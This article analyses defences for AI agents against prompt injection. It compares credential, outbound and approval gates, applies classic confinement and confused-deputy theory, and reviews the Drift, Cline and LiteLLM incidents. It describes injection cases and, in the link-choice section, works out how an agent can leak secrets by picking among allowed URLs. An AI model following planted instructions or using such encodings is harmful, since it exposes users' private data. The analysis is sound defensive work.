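# Restricting an AI agent's credentials or its web browsing: what each control protects and what it leaves open

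## What an agent knows, what it can reach and what it can send

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. People give agents access to private data because most useful jobs, such as sorting email, require it. That access also makes an agent worth attacking, and an attacker can often do so without breaking into anything, by putting text where the agent will read it.

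Developers commonly keep stored passwords and keys away from an agent, limit the network requests it can cause, and have a person confirm sensitive actions. These three controls protect different things. Protecting a password often doesn't protect what the password opens, because the model may already have read the contents.

### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes how that text leads to action. The developer gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the format of its inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The application around the model carries out the operation, such as a database query or a web request, and adds the output to the conversation. The model then continues, perhaps with another request, until it produces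 a final answer.

The model receives a tool's description and whatever the tool returns, but never the code behind it. So a mail tool can log in with a secret that the model never receives, as long as the developer keeps that secret in the application. A tool can also run somewhere other than the user's machine. Anthropic runs its web search and web fetch tools on its own servers, so the request for a page would not pass through a filter on the user's office network.

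The context is all the text the model receives at a given step. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents more robust to manipulation, says this includes the developer's standing instructions, the tool menu, the user's request, and every action and result so far. Files, mail and web pages enter the context as results, and some products add a memory of earlier sessions. In the basic loop, the application sends all of this again at every step, so an email the agent opened in its second step is still in the context at the ninth, when the agent is working on an unrelated task.

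Secrets also get into the context by accident. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reported on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected the computer's variables in bulk and leaked live passwords.

Unless the model runs on the user's own hardware, whatever is in the context has already gone to another company, and it can be stolen even if no agent misbehaves. Researchers at the security firm Dragos tested this over five months by sending AI providers nearly two million prompts that contained fake passwords and keys. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, thieves tried a couple of hundred of the fake keys on Amazon's cloud service, some within hours, and went on to make tens of thousands of requests with them.

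### Why planted instructions work

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them. The victim is usually the user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) says he named it after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone talks a model directly into producing embarrassing or forbidden output.

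David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre disputes the comparison with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field on a website and the database runs it. Developers can stop this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is the command, so the database never runs anything a visitor types. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. In his example, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs, and an applicant hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The model receives that line and the recruiter's own instruction as one run of text, and it only predicts what text comes next.

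Developers use markers to label which text comes from the user and which comes from a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. To find out why, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a classifier on the internal activity of four models to detect which speaker a model treats as the source of a passage. When text written in the style of a user appeared inside the marker for tool output, the classifier still gave it an average probability of 76 to 88% of being user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least as the user's words, and 70% of the time when it registered most. These models therefore distinguish speakers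 mainly by the style of the text. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

Instructions in a tool result can be legitimate, as *RAISED* points out, so training the model to ignore all of them would not be much of a remedy. During an ordinary errand, for example, a page may ask the customer to enter the code from their inbox, and an agent that refuses cannot finish the errand.

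An attack can also look like routine email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one that outside researchers reported in 2025, written as a follow-up about restructuring. The email told the recipient's AI assistant that it had full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing. Companies can plant such text too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data as part of its anti-abuse measures, and that the company has said it will stop.

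How often injection succeeds depends heavily on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from late 2025. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the agent's conversation before writing their injections, which real attackers can seldom do, and the organisers call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

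Newer models resist attacks better. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that an attacker given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, compared with 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test of browser use across 129 scenarios, 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with them. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on that result.

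The headline overstates what the test showed. Anthropic ran the test itself, and even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. More importantly, the safeguards include a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing tool calls, so the result reflects the model and the classifier together. Without safeguards and with extended thinking on, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Against Claude Mythos 5, also without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded. The Decoder itself cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and David C thinks there is a good chance of that. He advises accepting that the model can be confused and limiting what it can do by means that do not depend on a language model's judgement.

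### The lethal trifecta

Willison says an attacker who successfully injects instructions into an agent can steal data if the agent has three things, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (anything an attacker might have written) and some way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, the attacker's instructions can't reach it, or it can't send the data to a place where the attacker can read it, a step security people call exfiltration.

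A single tool can combine all three. A mailbox holds private data and anyone can write to it, so a tool that can both read and send mail is enough. Willison's other example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, which could read public bug reports from strangers, open private code and publish changes where strangers would see them. Any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image. A browser offers many more ways to do so. Anthropic's post on its defences against prompt injection lists opening addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files among the actions an attacker could exploit.

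When researchers reported thefts of this kind from commercial products, the vendors usually responded by blocking the channel through which the data left. Willison has little faith in products that promise to catch 95% of injections, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. For people who combine tools themselves, he thinks the only safe course is to avoid the combination.

The trifecta only tests for data theft. In one scenario from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, a marketing email contains instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, even though the assistant sends no data anywhere.

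It also treats "access to private data" as one condition, whether an agent is able to fetch the data or has already fetched it. That difference matters a great deal when choosing a control.

### The token and the diagnosis

An AI assistant might hold an access token for its user's mailbox, a string of characters that the mail provider accepts in place of a password. The application stores this token outside the assistant's context. When the user asks whether anything important has arrived, the assistant opens an email from a hospital containing a medical diagnosis. Later that day, the user asks for a summary of a web page in which somebody has planted instructions for AI assistants to write the user's latest medical news into the next web address they open.

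There are four things here that one might want to protect, and people often confuse them.

The token is a credential, meaning a string or session that proves a right of access. A thief who copies it can read the mailbox from another computer until the token expires or the user revokes it.

The token's authority is what it lets its user do, in this case search, read and send mail. An attacker can exploit that authority without seeing the token string by getting the agent to call the mail tool. The agent is then a confused deputy, the traditional name for a program that is tricked into using its privileges by someone who has fewer. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

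The rest of the mailbox may hold thousands of messages that the agent could open but has not. To steal those, an attacker needs the agent to call the mail tool again. A developer can put most of them out of reach by switching the tool off during the web task or limiting the agent's access to a single folder.

Once the agent has read the diagnosis in the mailbox, the diagnosis is in its context, and revoking the token does not remove it. An attacker can then steal it without access to the mailbox. The model can paraphrase it, translate it or shorten it to a code, so a filter that searches for the original sentence may miss it. A stolen diagnosis also does longer-lasting damage than a stolen token, because the user can replace the token in a few minutes but can't change the diagnosis.

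A token can end up in the same position as the diagnosis. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) set up a similar situation in the laboratory, where an agent summarises a page while a fake session token sits in its context. They count both access tokens and earlier private conversation as confidential values in the context. That is reasonable, because an attacker can ask for a token just as for the diagnosis once a developer has pasted the token into the model's instructions or the agent has come across it in a configuration file.

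### Where the three controls stand

A credential gate is any control that limits which stored credentials or logged-in sessions an agent can see or use. An outbound gate is any control on the network requests an agent can cause, including limits on web browsing. An approval gate requires a person to confirm an action before the agent carries it out.

Suppose the planted paragraph works on the model. The request then travels roughly like this, although products differ in the order:

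1. The model emits a request to open a web address, and it has written the diagnosis into that address. The token is not in the request, because the model has never seen it.
2. The application receives the request. If its rules class the action as sensitive, it stops and asks the user. This is the approval gate.
3. If the tool needs a credential, the application now adds it. In some designs a credential broker, a separate service that holds the real credential, does so after the request has left the agent. The credential gate stands here, and also earlier, when the developer decides which accounts the agent may use at all. A public web page needs no credential.
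4. The request heads for the network and meets the outbound gate. A common form is an allowlist, a list of the only destinations that the agent may contact.
5. The remote server receives the request. Its owner can read the full address, including anything the model wrote into it, and the reply goes back into the context.

Real products combine the gates. OpenAI says that most attacks it sees on ChatGPT are attempts to make the assistant pass secret information from a conversation to a third party, and that safety training stops most of those it knows of. For the rest it built Safe Url, which is meant to detect when a request would send out something the assistant learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. An outbound gate may therefore check a request's contents as well as its destination, and may leave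 the decision to a person.

In the mailbox example, the attacker might go after the token or the diagnosis, and the user has reason to care about both. Which control protects each?

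## What each control can guarantee in theory

Computer scientists worked on both problems long before AI agents existed. Protecting the diagnosis is an instance of the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from passing on data its user has given it. Misuse of the token's authority is the confused deputy problem. The two problems have different solutions, which is the main reason no single control protects everything in the mailbox example.

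In theory, a control can set limits that hold even when an injection succeeds completely, so they don't depend on how often a particular model falls for an attack.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, such as a tax calculator, on his own data. The operating system already keeps the program away from files the customer hasn't opened to it, and Lampson treats that part as solved. He worries that the program may secretly send its owner the data the customer does give it. A leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a wrong result, which would at least leave the customer with evidence.

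The diagnosis is in the same position as that data, because the user let the agent read it. The thief here is usually whoever planted the text, rather than the agent's developer. This difference hardly affects the analysis, because Lampson wants a method that works for any program, including one that leaks whenever it can, and an agent under an attacker's control is such a program.

He sorts the ways out into three kinds of channel:

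- A storage channel is a place where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. For an agent, a shared document would do.
- A legitimate channel carries information out as part of the program's job. Lampson's example is the bill. The owner has to get a copy of it, and the program can encode data in the amount. An agent's emails and web requests belong here.
- A covert channel is one that nobody intended to carry information. The program can vary how hard it works the machine, and another program can read the pattern from the slowdown. An agent could vary the timing of its requests.

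One of the storage channels lets a program that can only read files send information. On some systems, nobody can open a file for writing while another program is reading it, so the reading program can signal a one or a zero by holding a file open or leaving it closed. Fetching a web page can also send information, because the agent has to send an address to get the page.

Lampson's simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the program keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program. He says this is sufficient but "quite impractical". A more usable version lets the program call others only if they are trustworthy or also confined. For the legitimate and covert channels that remain, he proposes masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into them. He compares a masked bill to a purchase order. The customer works out the price from the vendor's published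 terms, and the vendor can accept or reject the order.

Full masking can take a lot of resources, so Lampson also considers tolerating a small leak. He estimates that a suitably restricted bill would carry only "a few bits or tens of bits". For covert channels, he suggests capping their capacity, which takes fewer resources than closing them. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing the covert ones would slow the system unreasonably.

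An outbound gate is meant to confine the agent. Cutting off every tool that can reach the outside comes close to total isolation, and the agent can still tell its user what is in the mailbox. Most products allow some requests, so they can only limit leaks. Products that remember earlier sessions also break Lampson's condition that a confined program keeps nothing between runs, and his other rules depend on that condition.

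### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler's licence covered that directory, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

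The user never obtained the licence, and no secret leaked. A credential broker would have made no difference, since the compiler used its own authority on a request that the operating system accepted as valid. OpenAI makes the same point about agents in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warning that a valid credential might allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

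Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output anywhere in the system directory, but a user with a legitimate right to that directory might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever the staff added another. Tymshare's engineers did add a way for the compiler to declare whether it was using its own authority or the user's. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the scheme didn't extend easily to privileges other than file access.

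Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler holding authority from two sources with no way to keep them apart. His solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to supply for it, and typing its name would have no effect.

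A developer can apply this to an agent by granting access separately for each task. For the web summary, the agent could fetch one page but would have no access to the mailbox. Planted text could still mention the mailbox, but the agent would have no credentials to open it.

The approach works less well when one task needs both private and public material. Hardy's compiler ran fixed code, so a programmer could make it always send statistics to one file and debugging output to the other. A language model has the user's request and the attacker's text in a single context, and it may use a valid capability on the attacker's behalf. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that developers can mitigate this flaw as they can the classical one. He repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those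 of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Taken literally, the rule would exclude many email assistants, because an agent reading a stranger's email would lose the right to search the mailbox, which the stranger doesn't have.

The confused deputy problem and the confinement problem are formally connected through information flow. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) defines what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks and relates this to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input must not influence trusted actions. Confinement concerns flow in the opposite direction, from private data to the outside, so a control can work well against one problem and badly against the other.

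### Four things to protect and three gates

The table lists the four things from the mailbox example against the three gates. The entries apply when the injection has succeeded and each gate works as its developer intended.

| What needs protection | Credential gate | Outbound gate | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token itself | Full protection while the token stays out of the agent's reach | Limits the leak if the token has entered the context | Helps only if the person notices the token in a request |
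| The token's authority | Reduces it, but leaves the remainder open to misuse | Blocks other services, but not misuse of a permitted one | Can stop any action that requires confirmation |
| Mail the agent has not read | Full protection for whatever it closes off | Does not prevent the reading | Can stop a search or the opening of a message |
| The diagnosis in the context | None | Limits the leak to what the open channels can carry | Helps only if the person notices the diagnosis in a request |

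A credential gate gives its strongest guarantee for the token itself. If the model never receives the token, it can't write it out, except by an extraordinarily lucky guess. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent finds a copy elsewhere, as the coding assistant with the missing configuration file did. An outbound gate then treats the token like any other text. An approval gate might help if the whole token appears in the address shown to the user, but it would help little if the agent spelled the token out over many requests, each for a harmless-looking page.

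Authority is harder to protect, because the agent needs some of it to do its job. The developer can make the token read-only or restrict it to one folder, but an attacker who controls the agent can use whatever access remains. An outbound gate helps block requests to unfamiliar services. If the mail provider is on the allowlist, however, the gate can't stop the agent from deleting messages or emailing the attacker, because those requests also go to the mail provider. An approval gate lets a person see a draft to an unknown recipient and recognise that nobody asked for it, which the other two controls can't tell from the token or the network address, but this depends on the person paying attention.

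Closing the account or folder to the agent protects any mail it hasn't yet read, until the developer opens it again. An outbound gate doesn't stop the agent from reading mail, so each message it opens is added to the context, which already contains the diagnosis. An approval gate could require approval before the agent opens each message, but hardly anyone would use an assistant that worked this way. Requiring approval once, before a search of the whole mailbox, seems more realistic.

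A credential gate doesn't protect the diagnosis, because the agent has already opened it and the gate controls only what the agent can open next. Revoking permission to send mail does remove one way out, but the control is then working as an outbound gate, and it leaves the web open. An approval gate depends on the person recognising the diagnosis, which the model can disguise by translating or encoding it. This gate is also weaker than Lampson's masking, in which the customer writes the bill himself, because the agent's user only accepts or refuses a request that the agent has written. If the user would accept any of 36 ordinary links, the agent can still pass on information by choosing among them.

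Only the outbound gate can limit the leak of the diagnosis without relying on the model's or the user's judgement. How well it does this depends on what it still lets through.

### How much an agent can leak by choosing a link

Without a gate on outbound requests, an agent can leak a whole diagnosis by writing it into a single web address. A list of permitted sites doesn't prevent this if the agent can still add any text after the site's name. A stricter gate permits only exact addresses, so the agent can't add text to them, but it can still leak information through its choice of which address to open.

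Suppose the gate permits N addresses and the agent makes k requests. The agent has N options for each request, so there are N^k possible sequences, and an attacker who sees the sequence can tell that many messages apart. The sequence therefore carries at most log2(N^k) = k·log2(N) bits.

The planted text only has to include the code, such as one page per letter. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that anyone with a larger website probably already has 36 pages in a search index, enough for the letters A to Z and the digits 0 to 9. It suggests that an agent should not visit the same address twice in one session, and adds that requests may reach the attacker out of order. The ban on repeat visits and the uncertain order both make the attack harder, and the formula can be adjusted to calculate by how much.

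| Requests | Conditions | Distinguishable messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from 36 addresses | Repeats allowed, order visible | 36^6 = 2,176,782,336 | 31.0 |
| 6 from 36 addresses | No repeats, order visible | 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 × 31 = 1,402,410,240 | 30.4 |
| 6 from 36 addresses | No repeats, order hidden | 1,402,410,240 ÷ 720 = 1,947,792 | 20.9 |
| 40 from 37 addresses | Repeats allowed, order visible | 37^40, about 5 × 10^62 | 208 |

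Barring repeated addresses reduces the information the attacker receives by only about 0.6 bits over six requests, because the agent still has 31 addresses to choose from for the last request. Hiding the order reduces it more, because six different addresses can arrive in 720 orders, which the attacker can no longer tell apart.

The last row of the table is an access key of 40 characters, each a letter, a digit or a hyphen. With one address per symbol, the agent needs 40 requests to spell it. A ban on repeated addresses would defeat this code, because a 40-character key must reuse at least one of the 37 addresses. But an attacker can get around the ban by setting up a separate page for each symbol in each position, or 40 × 37 = 1,480 pages. The agent then opens one page per position. No address repeats, and the order of the requests no longer matters because each address includes the position.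 Embrace The Red suggests that an attacker could extend the vocabulary to thousands of addresses.

Forty requests in a row might look odd, but many private facts can be leaked in far fewer. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or 19.9 bits, so even six requests without repeats or visible order can in principle identify one. If the attacker has a list of 1,000 medical conditions, two requests over 36 addresses can identify the user's diagnosis, because 36 × 36 is 1,296. A single choice between two pages can reveal whether the user has one particular condition. A gate that makes stealing a key laborious may therefore do very little to protect a diagnosis, and counting bits doesn't measure how much a given bit matters to the user.

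The formula assumes that the attacker can observe the requests, which is easy if he owns the pages. OpenAI notes in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) that websites commonly record the addresses that visitors request. If all the permitted pages belong to organisations whose records he cannot see, he learns nothing from the agent's choice of page. A short list of trusted sites can therefore protect data better than the size of N suggests. This protection is fragile, though, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a request that starts at a trusted site may end at the attacker's.

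The result is an upper limit on what the agent can leak through its choice of addresses. The attacker learns less if the model makes encoding mistakes or a request gets lost. The formula doesn't count the timing of requests or the decision whether to make one. With a single permitted address, it gives log2(1) = 0 bits, but the agent can still answer a yes-or-no question by opening the page or not. A cap on requests per session limits only that session, and an agent that reads the same email the next day can continue where it left off.

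*The Read-Only Lie*, an AI-assisted blog post, does the same calculation for a real attack that spelled out a user's details through links, and gets log2(27), or about 4.75 bits, for each choice among 27 links. It calls the route a covert channel in Lampson's sense. A web request seems closer to the bill, a legitimate channel, because it exists to carry an address to a server. The distinction affects the remedy, because one restricts a bill by fixing its form. The post proposes something similar for web requests, a gateway that does not send any part of an address that the agent chose. An agent behind this gateway could not follow links through documentation or turn to the next page of search results.

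### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers who can't calculate the capacity of every channel may want a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is an attempt at one, and it builds on Willison's trifecta. It names three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] the agent can change state or communicate externally.

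Until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these within a session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't restart with an empty context, a person must supervise it or the developer must find another reliable check.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can remove [A] by letting the assistant process only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. The developer can remove [B] by running the assistant without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment, and [C] by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. Any one of these changes would stop the assistant from forwarding the inbox.

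The Rule of Two goes further than the trifecta because [C] includes changing state, such as deleting a file. Willison (2025), in his blog series *Prompt injection*, liked that addition but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent with [A] and [C] can do harm without any private data, since a stranger's text can still cause it to change things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without [B] can change state and communicate freely only with systems that don't matter to the user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

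Ayzenberg's reply preserves the rule by defining [B] very broadly, so the developer has to know in advance which systems matter and may well overlook one. The other pairs also carry risks. An agent with [A] and [B] can't send anything out, but it can mislead its own user, as with the missed contract deadline. Meta says the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers or the agent's own mistakes, and warns that a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

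An agent can also partly keep a property that a checklist marks as absent. Meta describes a travel assistant that has [A] and [B]. The developer restricts its [C] by allowing only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones the agent has constructed. The agent can still choose among the allowed addresses, so if it has ten to pick from and an attacker can observe the choice, each request can leak up to 3.3 bits. Meta's web research assistant supposedly lacks [B], but Meta limits its access to private information only "beyond the initial prompt". Anything private that the user typed into that prompt is still in the agent's context while it has access to the web.

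### Why the order of events matters

The Rule of Two applies to a session, but an agent can change its configuration partway through. In Meta's example, an agent starts with [A] and [C], browses the internet, and then makes a one-way switch to [B] by disabling communication when it accesses internal systems. Whether this is safe depends on when communication is disabled.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes the rule in its simplest form. A monitor watches a program and stops it before it takes a forbidden step. The monitor has two states. It starts in a state that allows the program to send messages. As soon as the program reads a file, the monitor switches permanently to the other state, which blocks every send.

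Suppose the user wants the web summary and the mailbox check in the same session. If the agent does the summary first, the planted text enters the context. Before the agent opens the hospital's email, the application disables all outside communication except reading from the mail provider. The agent made all its web requests before reading the diagnosis, so none of them can contain it. The planted text may still control the agent, but the agent can't send anything to the attacker.

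Suppose the agent opens the email and the application closes the gate only later, perhaps when a filter detects something suspicious. Closing the gate prevents further leaks but doesn't undo any that have already happened. Six requests sent in the interval could have carried up to 31 bits, on the earlier assumption that the attacker can observe 36 pages. To get the same protection as before, the application has to close the gate as soon as the agent reads the email, before the agent can send another request.

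Meta describes an attack as a chain from [A] to [B] to [C], but the order is different in the mailbox example, where the agent reads the diagnosis hours before the planted text. The order makes no difference to the attacker, since the diagnosis is still in the context. Any request sent after both are in the context is dangerous. A developer who blocks private reads only after the agent has seen untrusted text would miss this case.

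Changes an agent makes before a gate closes can also remain in effect afterward. During the browsing stage, planted text might get a coding agent to schedule a program on the user's computer that uploads files at midnight. Disabling the browser before the agent reads anything private would not stop that program. Lampson requires everything a confined program calls to be confined too, so the outbound gate has to apply to the whole computer on which the agent's tools run.

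Schneider's rule is stricter than the user needs. After the agent has read one private email, the monitor would refuse even a request for the weather. Schneider shows that some excess strictness is unavoidable for a monitor that only watches a program as it runs. Whether a request reveals the diagnosis depends on whether the agent would have made a different request had the diagnosis been different, and a monitor observes only what the agent does. It can't enforce the absence of information flow exactly, so it has to enforce a stronger rule that also blocks some harmless requests. Information-flow control, which labels data and enforces in code where it may go, can block fewer harmless requests because it also considers which data went into each one.

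Schneider also shows that several such monitors working together enforce all of their rules at once. So adding another gate never weakens the first, as long as each can only forbid. But many products use an approval gate to let a person override the outbound gate's blocks. The limit on leaks then no longer holds for any request the person lets through.

In the mailbox example, the user can have both the mailbox check and the web summary if the application starts a new context for the web page. The new context must not contain the diagnosis, even in a memory of earlier sessions or a summary of the user's day.

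## Credential brokers and recorded thefts of keys

Keeping a token out of the agent's context protects it only from thieves who look for it there. According to published accounts of three large thefts from AI products between August 2025 and March 2026, the keys were in a vendor's cloud account or in the systems that build and publish software. A planted instruction probably enabled one of these thefts, but even in that case the agent never held the keys the thief wanted.

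### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, connects it to Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support tickets. Each company using this connection gave Drift an OAuth token, which lets one online service act for a user at another without the user's password.

According to The Record's *Salesloft*, the security firm Mandiant found that an intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025 and stole customers' tokens from Drift's cloud environment. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts of customer data ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. Larsen told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims.

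In these accounts, Drift's language model had no role in the theft, so hiding the tokens from the model would have made no difference. Much like a credential broker, Drift was a single service that stored working tokens for hundreds of companies.

Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, reports that the thief used its token to log in on 12 August and spent several days counting records and checking how much data could be exported from Salesforce. On 17 August the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token on 20 August. The security company Zscaler revoked its token after a warning, but its security chief, Sam Curry, said in CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* that "it didn't really matter by that point". Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July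 but left the token active while it made sure that nothing still depended on it.

The thief also tried a stolen token against Okta, which sells login and identity products. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says the attempt failed because of a single control. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from certain network addresses, and the thief connected from a different one. Okta has products to promote, but this control is a Salesforce setting, and Zscaler drew the same lesson from its own loss. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* says the company also escaped a similar token theft, which began in late October 2025 through another supplier. Address restrictions take work to set up, and many online services don't offer them.

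The thief searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys, so Larsen and colleagues believe the main aim was to get more credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text of its stolen support cases, where customers can paste them when asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. A broker would not have protected these credentials, because they were part of the stolen data.

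The thief also used Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Of the recorded thefts, this one most resembles the mailbox example, although it did not involve tricking an agent.

### Cline, early 2026

In December 2025 the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up a second agent, based on Claude, to sort bug reports posted on GitHub. Any GitHub user could post a report, and the agent could run shell commands, according to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026). The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the vulnerability and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). The title of each report went directly into the agent's prompt, so an attacker could put instructions there.

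The maintainers had limited the agent's credentials fairly well. Its GitHub token could read the code and write to bug reports, and the only secret directly exposed to it was the key for using Claude. A separate nightly job held the tokens for publishing new versions of Cline. But the agent's job and the nightly job shared a cache, where GitHub stores files to speed up later runs. An attacker who got the agent to run a command could plant files in the cache, and the nightly job would later run them with access to the publishing tokens.

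The Hacker News attributes the flaw to excessive permissions, which is correct as long as those permissions include shell access. A review of the agent's credentials alone would have found little wrong. The nightly job acted as a confused deputy, using its own authority on files that a stranger had supplied through the agent.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January and published it on 9 February after several attempts to reach the company. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. The team deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version, and then checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed token still worked. On 17 February somebody used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent. That version stayed up for about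 eight hours. Rizwan says that it contained no malicious code and that nobody stole user data.

It is less certain how the thief got the token. Khan saw signs of cache tampering around the start of February, and called the bug-report agent the most obvious way in without claiming to know. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* expresses high confidence that an actor found Khan's public test repository, planted instructions in issue titles and took the tokens on 27 January. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an actor exploiting the flaw eight days after Khan published it. That can't be quite right, because by 17 February Cline had already removed the agent and the thief needed only the token.

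If the January date is correct, the thief used the token 21 days after stealing it. A token that expired within minutes would have been useless by then. Cline no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens, and GitHub now confirms the identity of each publishing job as it runs. An attacker who controls the publishing job could presumably still publish during the run, so Cline's removal of the shared cache from jobs with publishing rights is also important.

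### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway that holds a company's keys for many AI providers and forwards requests to them. In *Security Townhall Updates*, its chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say they believe the attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. A compromised copy of Trivy ran in the same environment as the release process and could read the release keys, which LiteLLM kept there as long-lived secrets. The attackers then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main registry for Python software. This attack didn't involve tricking a language model either.

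The two versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they contained code designed to collect cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from any computer that installed them, and to upload these to models.litellm.cloud, an address the company doesn't own. Willison listed 31 files and folders that the code searched, including command histories, cryptocurrency wallets and a file that can hold the token for a secrets vault. FutureSearch, the company that first alerted PyPI, reports in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware also spread to Kubernetes clusters, groups of servers that run a company's applications.

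Dholakia and Jaff plan to run security scans separately from releases and to use short-lived release credentials. Either change would probably have made this theft harder, but the separation matters more because a compromised scanner could use even a short-lived key while it was valid. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image avoided the malware because the image fixed the exact version of every component. On computers that installed the malware, an outbound gate with an allowlist would have blocked the upload, unless somebody had approved the address because it contained LiteLLM's name.

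### How a broker handles a request

A credential broker keeps long-lived keys off the machine where the agent works, so it would have left less for the LiteLLM malware to find. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) cites the LiteLLM theft as a reason to build such a broker. Hartman says the wider campaign stole more than 300 gigabytes of credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities, but LiteLLM's notice doesn't confirm these figures.

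Hartman's document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal in the Internet Engineering Task Force's format for work in progress. This version was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The draft describes a design and the threats to it but includes no measurements from a working system.

In the mailbox example, a broker that acts as a proxy would work like this:

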